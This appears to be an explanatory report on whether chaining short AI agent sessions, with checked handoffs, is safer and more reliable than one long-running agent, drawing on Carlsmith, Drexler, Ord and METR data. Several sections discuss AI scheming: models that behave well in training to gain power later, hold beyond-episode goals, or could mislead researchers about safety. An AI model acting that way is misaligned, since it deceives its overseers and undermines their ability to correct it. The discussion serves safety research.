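# Chaining short AI agent sessions in place of one long-running agent

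## What the proposal is and why short sessions are thought safer

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, run programs and check the results, repeating these steps until it finishes a task or stops. Some agents now work for days on a single objective. Some AI safety researchers would rather split long projects into many short runs, each with a fresh start, a limited assignment and a definite end, and have a person or another agent pass the work from one run to the next. They hope developers would then not need to train an AI to pursue distant goals, which they argue give it more reason to deceive the people overseeing it.

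Suppose a company wants to move a program of half a million lines from one programming language to another in three weeks. It could give the whole job to a unified long-running agent, which keeps one objective and one continuous history throughout. Or it could use a chain, which is a series of sessions run back to back, with a hundred sessions of about five hours each. A session is one agent's continuous run, from a fresh start to its stop. Session 41 starts with no memory of the previous forty. It reads a note from session 40, opens the files, translates one module, runs the tests, writes a note for session 42 and ends. Passing on the unfinished work is called a handoff, and the note is a handoff note. The shared state is everything that outlasts a session, including files, code history, task lists, logs and notes. Some handoffs may go through a person. A checkpoint is a point where work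 stops until a person or a program has reviewed it.

Engineers have already done work on this scale. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had Anthropic's Claude models rewrite its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. (Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.) The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes four separate working copies of the code with sixteen Claude agents on each, and two adversarial reviews before every saved change. The translation took about two days, but none of it compiled, and Claude spent about twelve more hours on roughly 1,600 compiler errors. Willison (2026) quotes totals of 690 million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input, at a cost of about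 $165,000.

No model could have held all that in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The Bun output alone would fill GPT-4.1's large window of 1,047,576 tokens more than 650 times. The engineering notes *Building an internal agent* explain that an agent that runs out of room must either give up or compact, which means replacing its history with a summary so that it can go on working. A unified agent on the three-week rewrite would have to compact repeatedly. Each time it would in effect hand off to itself, since anything the summary omits is lost unless it is still in a file. Both arrangements therefore lose information, but a handoff between sessions gives someone a chance to check the work, redirect it or stop it, whereas a compacting agent continues toward its objective without that chance for review.

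The software around the model, known as the harness, runs its tools, manages its memory, and starts and stops its sessions. Systems with many agents often also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and these become outdated as models improve. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers built context resets into the harness. Such resets turn one long run into something like a chain of short sessions, whether or not safety was the aim.

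"Long" has several meanings. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the number of sequential steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to, and a system's ability to keep information from one session to the next. A chain tries to finish a long task with agents that each see little of it, and relies on the shared state for memory. A model's "time horizon" is a separate measure of ability. It is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

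### Why distant goals are the worry

Long runs carry a risk even if the model has no hidden motives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. A model that persists at a task has more opportunities to do something its users would not approve of. This problem comes from the model trying too hard at its task, and shorter runs might well reduce it. The main argument for short sessions, however, concerns the goals that a model acquires in training.

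In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines "scheming" as behaving well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained with ordinary methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He describes this figure as a gut estimate, and names training on shorter-horizon tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

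The reason is that scheming has three requirements. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must have a beyond-episode goal, meaning that it cares about what happens after the training episode ends. (An episode is roughly the period whose results training rewards or penalises.) And it must judge that scoring well now will give it or other AIs power that later serves this goal. Without a beyond-episode goal, the model has no reason to scheme.

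Carlsmith thinks training on long tasks makes goals of that kind more likely, though his reasons are tentative. He worries that a model trained on month-long episodes has practice in tracing distant consequences and a better picture of them, so less has to change inside it before it takes up a goal with no end date. He also has a hunch that such a model will more readily extend its concern to the indefinite future, but admits that he does not know how to justify it. Month-long episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about the following year. Training penalises a model that openly gives up reward within an episode for something later, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month.

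Goals a year away raise a further problem, because nobody has time to run many year-long trials. A developer who wants a model to maximise next year's profit will probably reward it today for steps that look likely to raise that profit. If this works, the model ends up with a goal about outcomes that the training could not measure. The developer's guesses about which steps will help are also too noisy to show which goal the model has learned. They may not distinguish a model that pursues the company's success from one that does so regardless of the harm to outsiders.

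### Steering a short-sighted AI

Companies will still want long-term optimisers, because they have goals like "make as much money as possible this year". Carlsmith asks about a narrower use, the research needed to make AI safe, and thinks much of it doesn't require training AIs to be long-term optimisers. Models can draft papers under close supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in a codebase or attack a system for an afternoon to test its security. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that alignment research as a field may aim at a distant outcome without any individual AI in it doing so.

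One complication is that people care about the long-term side effects of short tasks. A lab wants its model to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years, and training a model to be harmless in this sense may itself push it towards long-term concerns. Carlsmith answers that people can do some of the reasoning about where a model's proposals would lead themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent pessimists about AI risk, raise a harder objection. Some necessary tasks may be both long-term and beyond human ability, and then, it seems, only a superhuman AI with long-term goals could do them. Carlsmith rejects this inference with a counterexample that is central to the case for chains. In it, a person wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. She asks an AI for a plan, then for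 each next step as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward she gives for the current step, and it is too weak to seize control of the reward process. If she can recognise a good next step that she could never have invented, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that actually lead towards the billion.

Over the year, the two of them accomplish something superhuman and long-term, though the AI's own final aim stops at the next reward. Carlsmith grants that the AI's plans apply optimising power to the future, which could be taken to mean that the arrangement contains a dangerous long-term optimiser, but they do so only in the form that her approval rewards. In a footnote he suggests it may be best to think of such an AI as "a succession of distinct agents, each optimizing over very short timescales". A chain of sessions is a literal version of this. In the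 code rewrite, a programmer who could not translate a module in five hours can still run its tests, read the difficult parts and decide whether session 42 should build on it.

### Drexler's bounded services

The idea has an older source that doesn't start with a single agent to divide up. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of a very wide range of services, including the service of developing new services. These services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but good engineering would apply all of that knowledge to the translation. Trying to preserve itself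 or gather resources would only interfere with the task.

Drexler thought this could hold even where the larger problem is long-term. People would still make the strategic decisions, because speed matters less there than in combat or trading and because people can evaluate advice. He did not claim that this removes the danger, and noted that the organisations using such services might eagerly pursue power. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after language models arrived, he judged that the abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

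Drexler's services are a poor match for the rewrite in one respect, because they are largely separate products that developers build and test for particular purposes. The hundred sessions of the rewrite would most likely all run one general-purpose model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If training has given that model a distant goal, every session starts with that goal.

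### A short session is not a short training episode

Carlsmith separates two concepts that are often confused under the word "episode". The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which the consequences of an action feed back into training. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this span is at most six months, because later events cannot affect the updates, and it may be far shorter. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-looking unit developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, but Carlsmith urges readers not to assume that they do. Below, "training episode" means the incentivized episode.

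A small game shows how the episode that developers define can differ from the period over which training shapes behaviour. Each day an agent may either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Training with simple policy gradients, a common family of methods, teaches the agent to take the point. But Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) with another method, Q-learning, set up to ignore all reward from future episodes. Of five agents in one set of results, three learned to take the point and two learned to give it away almost 90% of the time. Training had shaped the behaviour of those two over a period longer than the one-day episode.

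Choosing among trained agents can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a thousand agents on a hundred games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to improve its last would be more likely to be kept. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be weaker, often much weaker, than direct training. Still, a company that tried several models and kept the one whose chains finished the most projects would be applying some of this pressure.

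If each "day" in the game is read as a "session", the game becomes a small chain, with the 10 points standing for a helpful handoff. The length of a session doesn't show which lesson the model learned, because sessions are part of how people run a model and it is training episodes that shape it. A developer could train a model on month-long projects and then deploy it in twenty-minute sessions, and the model would retain whatever the training had instilled. A harness can also use compaction to keep a model trained on short episodes going for weeks. Everyday usage of "episode" blurs this distinction. Chen and colleagues define an episode as one complete attempt at a task, possibly spread over several sessions, which makes the entire three-week rewrite a single episode.

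Carlsmith's argument is about training. Splitting the work of a model that already has long-term goals into short sessions is useful because it adds points for inspection and limits what the model can do in one session, but it does not change those goals.

### Four reasons for doubt

Carlsmith lists four grounds on which someone could accept the billion-dollar example and remain pessimistic. He calls them all fair.

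Some work may be too hard for people even to check; Yudkowsky's favoured example is steerable nanotechnology. Carlsmith is slightly reassured that if an AI can persuade people to reward plans that will not work, they will get attractive plans that fail, which is better than plans for a takeover. That offers little reassurance when the work is itself an assessment of whether an AI is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even agents with no intention of sabotage could lead researchers to believe that an egregiously misaligned AI is safe. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that can be tested by experiments or formal methods than about conceptual work, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. A program rewrite is relatively easy to check, because the compiler catches some errors and tests catch many of the others.

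Developers may also lack the control over goals assumed in the example. A model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time, and both goals may earn the same reward. The problem is more serious in the billion-dollar story, because the person rewards each step according to whether it seems to lead to a distant result. Carlsmith describes almost exactly this method for deliberately giving a model long-term goals through short episodes. It could produce an AI with the short-sighted goal of winning the person's approval, or one that wants the billion dollars.

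Opinions differ on which outcome to expect. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that developers will not run reinforcement learning (training by reward) over year-long stretches, and perhaps over a week or a month at most. He therefore expects, by default, a model that seeks whatever reward it can get within that time rather than one that aims to take over the world. He sees no argument that rules out a short-term habit of deception generalising to longer tasks, but he doesn't think that is the most likely outcome.

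*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives less reassuring odds. Among near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, its main author tentatively puts 55% on those that care only about the current episode. The other 45% want reward beyond it: 25% for models that would play along in training to protect that goal, and 20% for models that would not. Human writing refers to an AI by its model name, and developers train a consistent character into it, so a model may come to count every copy with the same weights as itself. Carlsmith's succession of distinct agents would then be a single agent in the respect that matters here, because each would count the others' reward as its own. These are guesses, and the author thinks that models' concept of self is probably very malleable, but they are a reason not to assume that a model run in short sessions cares only about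 the current one.

Even a truly short-sighted system may be easy to turn into a dangerous one. Yudkowsky has described a hypothetical planner as one line of code away from being something very dangerous. Carlsmith agrees that the conversion is fairly easy, but replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, including a well-aligned AI, and that this does not mean they all pose the same problem from the start. The conversion is particularly easy with chains, because a harness that keeps launching sessions towards one standing objective, with no person involved between them, already contains most of the loop that Yudkowsky has in mind.

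The remaining doubt is that developers may get better results by training long-horizon agents directly, which would give them a commercial reason to do so. Carlsmith suspects people may well build such agents whether or not safety work requires them.

### Two separate questions

The proposal therefore has to pass two tests. The chain must produce a working program after three weeks and a hundred handoffs, without using too much money or reviewers' time. It must also keep the model's goals from extending much beyond the current session. It could pass either test and fail the other. A model with goals spanning decades might deliver the rewrite on schedule, and a model with no goals beyond the current session might produce modules that do not fit together.

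The tests also conflict with each other. If session 41 cares about nothing after its own end, it has no motive of its own to leave a useful note for session 42. Developers can supply one by having a reviewer grade the note immediately. Or they can reward session 41 for how well session 42 does, which may produce better notes but makes the training episode longer.

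## Dividing a project into parts that can be checked

Splitting a project into a hundred sessions creates a hundred places where it can fail. Whether the split makes a working result more or less likely depends mostly on what happens between sessions.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed the simplest model of those odds in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which reanalysed results from METR. This research organisation gives AI agents software and reasoning tasks and compares their success with the time human experts need. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human expert needs. Such an agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

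In Ord's model, an agent's chance of completing a task depends only on the task's total length, not on how it is divided. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours succeeds at a 40-hour task about 6% of the time, because the task is four half-lives long. If the task is split into ten 4-hour pieces, each with a fresh session, the agent succeeds at each piece 76% of the time. But the project needs all ten pieces to succeed, and 0.76 to the tenth power is again about 6%.

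The gain comes from checking each piece and retrying the bad ones. Suppose a reviewer recognises every bad piece and allows up to three tries. Each piece then has a 1.4% chance of failing all three, so the whole project succeeds about 87% of the time and takes about 52 hours of agent work on average. If the reviewer applies the same perfect check only at the end of the undivided 40-hour task, three tries give an 18% chance of success. Matching 87% would mean allowing about thirty tries, with an average of about 550 hours of work. Checking each piece does better because an error then wastes 4 hours of work instead of 40.

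Handoffs reduce this gain. If each of the nine handoffs keeps the work intact 97% of the time (an assumed figure), all nine do so 76% of the time, and the project's chance of success drops from 87% to 66%. The same loss limits how many pieces are worth making. Twenty pieces of 2 hours give a 54% chance, and forty pieces of 1 hour give 30%, even though the check makes each piece almost certain to succeed. With these numbers, eight to ten pieces is about the best division.

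### How good the check has to be

No real check catches everything. The table shows the same project, with ten pieces and up to three tries per piece, when the check misses some bad pieces but never rejects a good one.

| Bad pieces the check catches | Success if handoffs lose nothing | Success if each handoff is intact 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 66% |
| 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 38% |
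| 50% | 22% | 17% |
| 0% | 6% | 5% |

A check that misses one bad piece in ten does as much damage as all nine handoffs together. False alarms do less damage, but a check that catches every bad piece and rejects one good piece in ten still lowers the 87% to 72%, because each false alarm uses up a try.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a formula for a check with a single retry. If a piece fails with probability e, the check catches a share q of failures, and the retry fails with probability r, the piece ends up bad with probability e(1 − q) + eqr. The first term covers failures the check misses, and the second covers failures it catches but the retry doesn't fix. Both q and r are easy to overestimate.

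The share q falls when the worker and the checker have the same blind spots. Suppose a checking model would catch 90% of bad pieces, but in a fifth of cases whatever misled the worker also misleads the checker. It then catches only 72%, and the ten-piece project's chance of success falls to about 40%, even with lossless handoffs. Anchan and Sen offer the untested hypothesis that a reviewer with a fresh context will share fewer failures with the worker than an agent rechecking its own work in the same session, which would favour chains.

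The weaker assumption in the worked example may be that a retry is independent of the first try. METR's data suggest that it often isn't. According to an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, where independent runs would have given about 60%. So some tasks are beyond a given agent. If one piece in ten is beyond the agent, and the others fail just often enough to keep the first-try success rate at 76%, three tries and a perfect check give the project only a 34% chance of success. Such a piece needs something other than another identical session, perhaps a different model or a person.

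### Whether the failure rate is really constant

Ord's model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as tasks it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. The model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

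In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton (2026) found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

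A falling failure rate would be bad for chains, because each handoff would replace a session that had survived its riskiest early hours with a new one that hadn't. With k at 0.6 and the same 10-hour half-life, the undivided 40-hour task succeeds 20% of the time, but splitting it into ten pieces, each run in a fresh session without checks, lowers that to 2%.

But the curves alone can't show that the failure rate falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve can arise when every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the curve flattens as if agents became more reliable with time. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations because they show how much of the failure comes from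 the task and how much from luck. Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate.

That second finding is fragile. In the newer release, it disappears when the analysis keeps only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. Even where it holds, it could mean that longer tasks are harder per minute rather than that agents get worse as they go. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that runs the same task at several lengths.

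If the rate does rise, dividing the task helps even without checks. With k at 2, the undivided task almost never succeeds, while ten fresh unchecked pieces succeed 33% of the time. So the data don't show whether unchecked division helps or hurts. The case for checked division is stronger, because it beats the undivided task by a wide margin at each value of k below. With a perfect check, three independent tries and the 97% handoffs, the ten-piece project succeeds 53% of the time at k = 0.6, 66% at k = 1 and 75% at k = 2.

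The rate may rise because text piles up in a long session. Anchan and Sen prove that in their model, an unchecked chain can never beat a single agent whose accuracy does not depend on how much text it is carrying, because handoffs then bring losses and no gains. If accuracy falls as text accumulates, a chain can do better on long tasks, provided it gains more accuracy from fresh starts than it loses in handoffs.

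They tested this on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, some of which referred back to amounts from earlier entries. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, worked through a hundred ledgers of each length, once as a single agent and once as a chain that handed off to a new agent every five transactions. The chain reached the right final balance on 64% of the 20-transaction ledgers, 18% of the 50-transaction ledgers and 10% of the 100-transaction ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent. Fresh starts therefore helped even without a reviewer, but 90% of the chains still failed on the longest ledgers. In their mathematical model, the best length for each piece grows with the square root of the handoff loss, so if a handoff loses four times as much, the pieces should be twice as long.

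### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took both division and checking to an extreme. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote out a whole solution in one go did well with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but their accuracy collapsed beyond that.

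MAKER gives every move to a separate agent, which here means a single call to a model. The agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and the next agent starts from there.

Several agents answer the same question independently, with no outside checker, until one answer leads every other by k votes. (This k is unrelated to Hamilton's.) The system also discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues had also noticed that badly formatted replies tended to come from an agent whose reasoning had already gone wrong, so the system does not try to repair them, although earlier coding tools often did.

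If a single reply is right with probability p, and if in the worst case all the wrong replies agree with one another, the chance of getting through s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At 99% accuracy per reply, one agent working without votes would make an error about every hundred moves. Requiring a lead of 3 votes cuts the error rate to about one in 970,000 per step, but over 1,048,575 steps that leaves only about one chance in three of a perfect run. A lead of 4 cuts the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%, while using about a third more computing than a lead of 3.

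The lead in votes that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only a little faster than the length of the task. The cost rises very steeply with the number of steps given to each agent, because two votes count as the same only if they match on every step. At 99% accuracy per step, giving each agent a hundred steps would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and a thousand steps by about 23,000. This increase comes from requiring votes to match exactly, so it doesn't show that the five-hour sessions of the code rewrite are uneconomic. Tests and reviewers can accept two modules that work equally well even if they have almost no lines in common.

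For the real run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because their formula predicted that it would cost far less than the other commercial models they compared. They aimed for a 95% chance of success, and a lead of 3 was enough for that as long as the model erred on fewer than about four steps in a thousand. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

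They also argue that narrow steps improve safety. An agent with only one step to do can be given a very limited view of the world, which makes it easier to contain and audit, and small models may avoid some of the dangers of more capable ones. An agent that sees one arrangement of disks and then stops has very little opportunity to pursue a long-term plan.

### Where the method stalls

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every prompt included a strategy people already knew, so no agent had to work out the steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguished "execution" from "insight" and studied only execution.

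The information passed between agents was also small and complete, since an agent needs only the position of the disks to continue. This is essential over a million steps, where Anchan and Sen show that handoffs must fail no more than about once in a million, however good the voting is. Handoffs in some smaller tasks come close to this. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a simulated household in which one agent explores and a second carries out the chore. The first need only report, for example, that an egg is on a particular countertop. In the paper's online shopping task, however, the first agent has to summarise products, prices and options, and the second cannot choose a product that the summary left out.

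The last condition is that errors are mostly independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells agent software, states this assumption. If errors are independent, five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. Extra votes soon stop helping when agents make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of steps, and on one in a hundred of those every voter makes the same mistake. The vote then fails on one step in 10,000 however many agents take part, which comes to about a hundred errors over the Hanoi run.

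MAKER's own run showed a hint of this. At step 10,241, several agents read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. It took 18 votes for the correct move to win, more than at any other step.

The same weakness made one-step agents fail on larger versions of a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces change places along a line by sliding and jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested these agents with the full strategy again in the prompt. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method solved puzzles only up to 11 pieces a side and broke down at 12, which takes 168 moves, even with voting that required a lead of 3 votes.

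The model was almost always right on most of those moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few more likely. If a reply is right 40% of the time and the wrong replies agree, requiring a lead of 3 votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 picks it less than 2% of the time. Each agent sees only the current position, so no later agent can detect the error and go back.

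Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the agents look further ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. The agents work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on what those longer runs imply. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side. The system would still accept a unanimous mistake, since only disagreement triggers the longer runs. The hard steps also differed considerably between models, which suggests that a chain could benefit from mixing them. The result is a reason not to make sessions in any chain as short as possible, because an agent may need to look a little way ahead to notice that its own step is wrong.

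*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports on a system for operating phones that divides the work between separate agents for planning, deciding and acting. Removing this division lowered success by 26 percentage points on one set of 90 tasks, but the division brought no significant gain on short tasks confined to a single screen. After an agent types text, a program also reads it back from the phone to check it. Removing that check made no significant difference on a standard benchmark, so even a sensible-looking check may add little if the error it looks for rarely affects whether the task succeeds.

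### Which projects come apart cleanly

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, offered a way to tell which projects suit this approach. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins them. If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the second watchmaker finishes a unit 90% of the time, while the first finishes a watch less than once in 20,000 attempts.

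The stable units correspond to checked pieces, and the way a watch is made allows them to exist. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each unit affect one another strongly and the units affect one another only weakly. Over a short period, each unit in such a system behaves almost as if the others were not there.

The code rewrite divides well into parts that can be checked. The old program already fixes what each module has to do and how it connects to the rest, so a session can translate one module and test much of it with little knowledge of the others. The modules are still weakly connected, so the Bun translation did not compile when the pieces first came together. The errors took little work to fix because the compiler listed each one and its location.

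In a discovery project, by contrast, nobody can list the pieces at the start. If session 12 finds that the suspected cause of a fault is wrong, the plan for sessions 13 to 100 is useless. In Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, a person avoids this problem by asking for one step at a time. Each step is then much harder to check, because the person has to judge whether it is promising, without a test as definite as the position of the disks.

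Design causes a different problem when the parts constrain one another. A data format chosen in session 3 may pass every test at the time and turn out to be unworkable in session 60. Fixing it may mean reopening nearly sixty sessions' work. Even a careful reviewer will miss this kind of fault if she looks at one piece at a time. If half of a project's faults lie between the pieces, checking each piece can catch at most half of all the faults, which in the table above means 22% success before any handoff losses.

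The planner has some control over this. Simon's idea suggests dividing the project where the connections are weakest and keeping tightly linked decisions inside one session, even if the sessions end up very unequal in length. But someone has to know where those places are. In a small experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents find the divisions themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split each problem and others voted on the proposals, and the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. However, textbooks already describe how to split up multiplication. When a project has no such known divisions, whoever divides the work has to think about the whole project, months ahead if necessary. If a person does this, the agents can still plan only for their own sessions, but an orchestrator trained on how whole projects turn out would itself be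 a long-term planner.

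## How a single long session holds up

Chaining short sessions is worth the handoffs only if it works better than letting one agent run until it finishes, and single agents keep getting better at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which was then around 50 minutes for the best models and had been doubling about every seven months. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about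 every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon by how long tasks take a human expert who is new to the project. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster, so a week-long horizon does not mean that an agent works for a week. It also does not mean that the agent kept its whole history in view. METR runs some models in Claude Code or Codex, two harnesses that can compact a long history, so some of the measured agents may already have been continuing from a compacted history, much like agents in a chain of short sessions.

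METR also defines long tasks strictly. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems can easily be divided up. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The horizon therefore measures agents on work that is hardest to split into a chain. The code rewrite has many separate modules, so by METR's rule it is a shorter task than its size suggests.

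The growth rate is better established than the horizon itself. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put a 40-hour horizon between about 17 and 92 hours.

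### Longer horizons, fewer handoffs

In the previous section's example, an agent with a half-life of 10 hours attempted a 40-hour task. It needed ten checked pieces and lossless handoffs to reach an 87% chance of success. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours has a 50% chance of finishing the same task in one run, and three tries with a perfect check at the end raise that to 87.5%. At the current pace, half-lives take about seven months to double twice, from 10 hours to 40.

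The stronger agent can also work in a chain, but it does best with a much shorter one. If each handoff has a 97% chance of keeping the work intact, splitting the task into ten pieces gives the agent a 76% chance of success, which is worse than three tries at the undivided task. Two pieces of 20 hours give it a 92% chance. As horizons rise, the performance case for a hundred short sessions weakens, but there is still a case for checking halfway.

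These figures again assume that retries are independent, which is often untrue of real agents. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try at a mixed task is a coin toss and the same pattern holds at 40 hours, the chance that at least one of three tries at the undivided task succeeds is only about 62%.

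Shortening the pieces may also stop helping below a certain length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer ones. Cutting a five-hour piece into half-hour pieces should therefore make each one much easier, but cutting those into three-minute pieces would add many more handoffs for little gain, at least if pieces of a project behave like METR's separate tasks.

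### Work without a clear test

In its update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgment, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training by reward works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check the choice of a research direction.

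Results from ordinary workplaces are also weaker than the horizons suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a METR-style estimate for the best models in September (26.7 hours at 80% success) with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is probably real, but an 80% threshold may exaggerate it. If a fifth of what staff ask for is impossible for any agent, agents won't reach 80% success at any task length.

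A single long-running agent is least reliable on tasks where success is hard to define. A chain of short sessions also loses most of its advantage on these tasks, because that advantage comes from checking each piece of work.

### What changes as a session goes on

Models use information less well as their context fills, and they repeat mistakes they find in their own history. Both problems have long worried people who build agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) separated the two with a task that needed no planning. Models were given a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong.

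The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made at the hundredth turn. Many models did worse at that turn than at earlier turns even when their history was entirely correct, which suggests that length alone also reduces accuracy. The largest models were mostly unaffected by length, but they still did worse after a history of errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not. With any model, a fresh session removes bad history from the context, though wrong answers may survive in the files.

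Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize MLE Agents* that newer models still slow down over a few hours. They tested six models on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning systems. An agent writes training code, runs it and tries to improve it based on the result. It earns a medal if its final entry would have placed high enough among the human competitors. Each model worked alone for up to six hours per contest at its highest reasoning setting.

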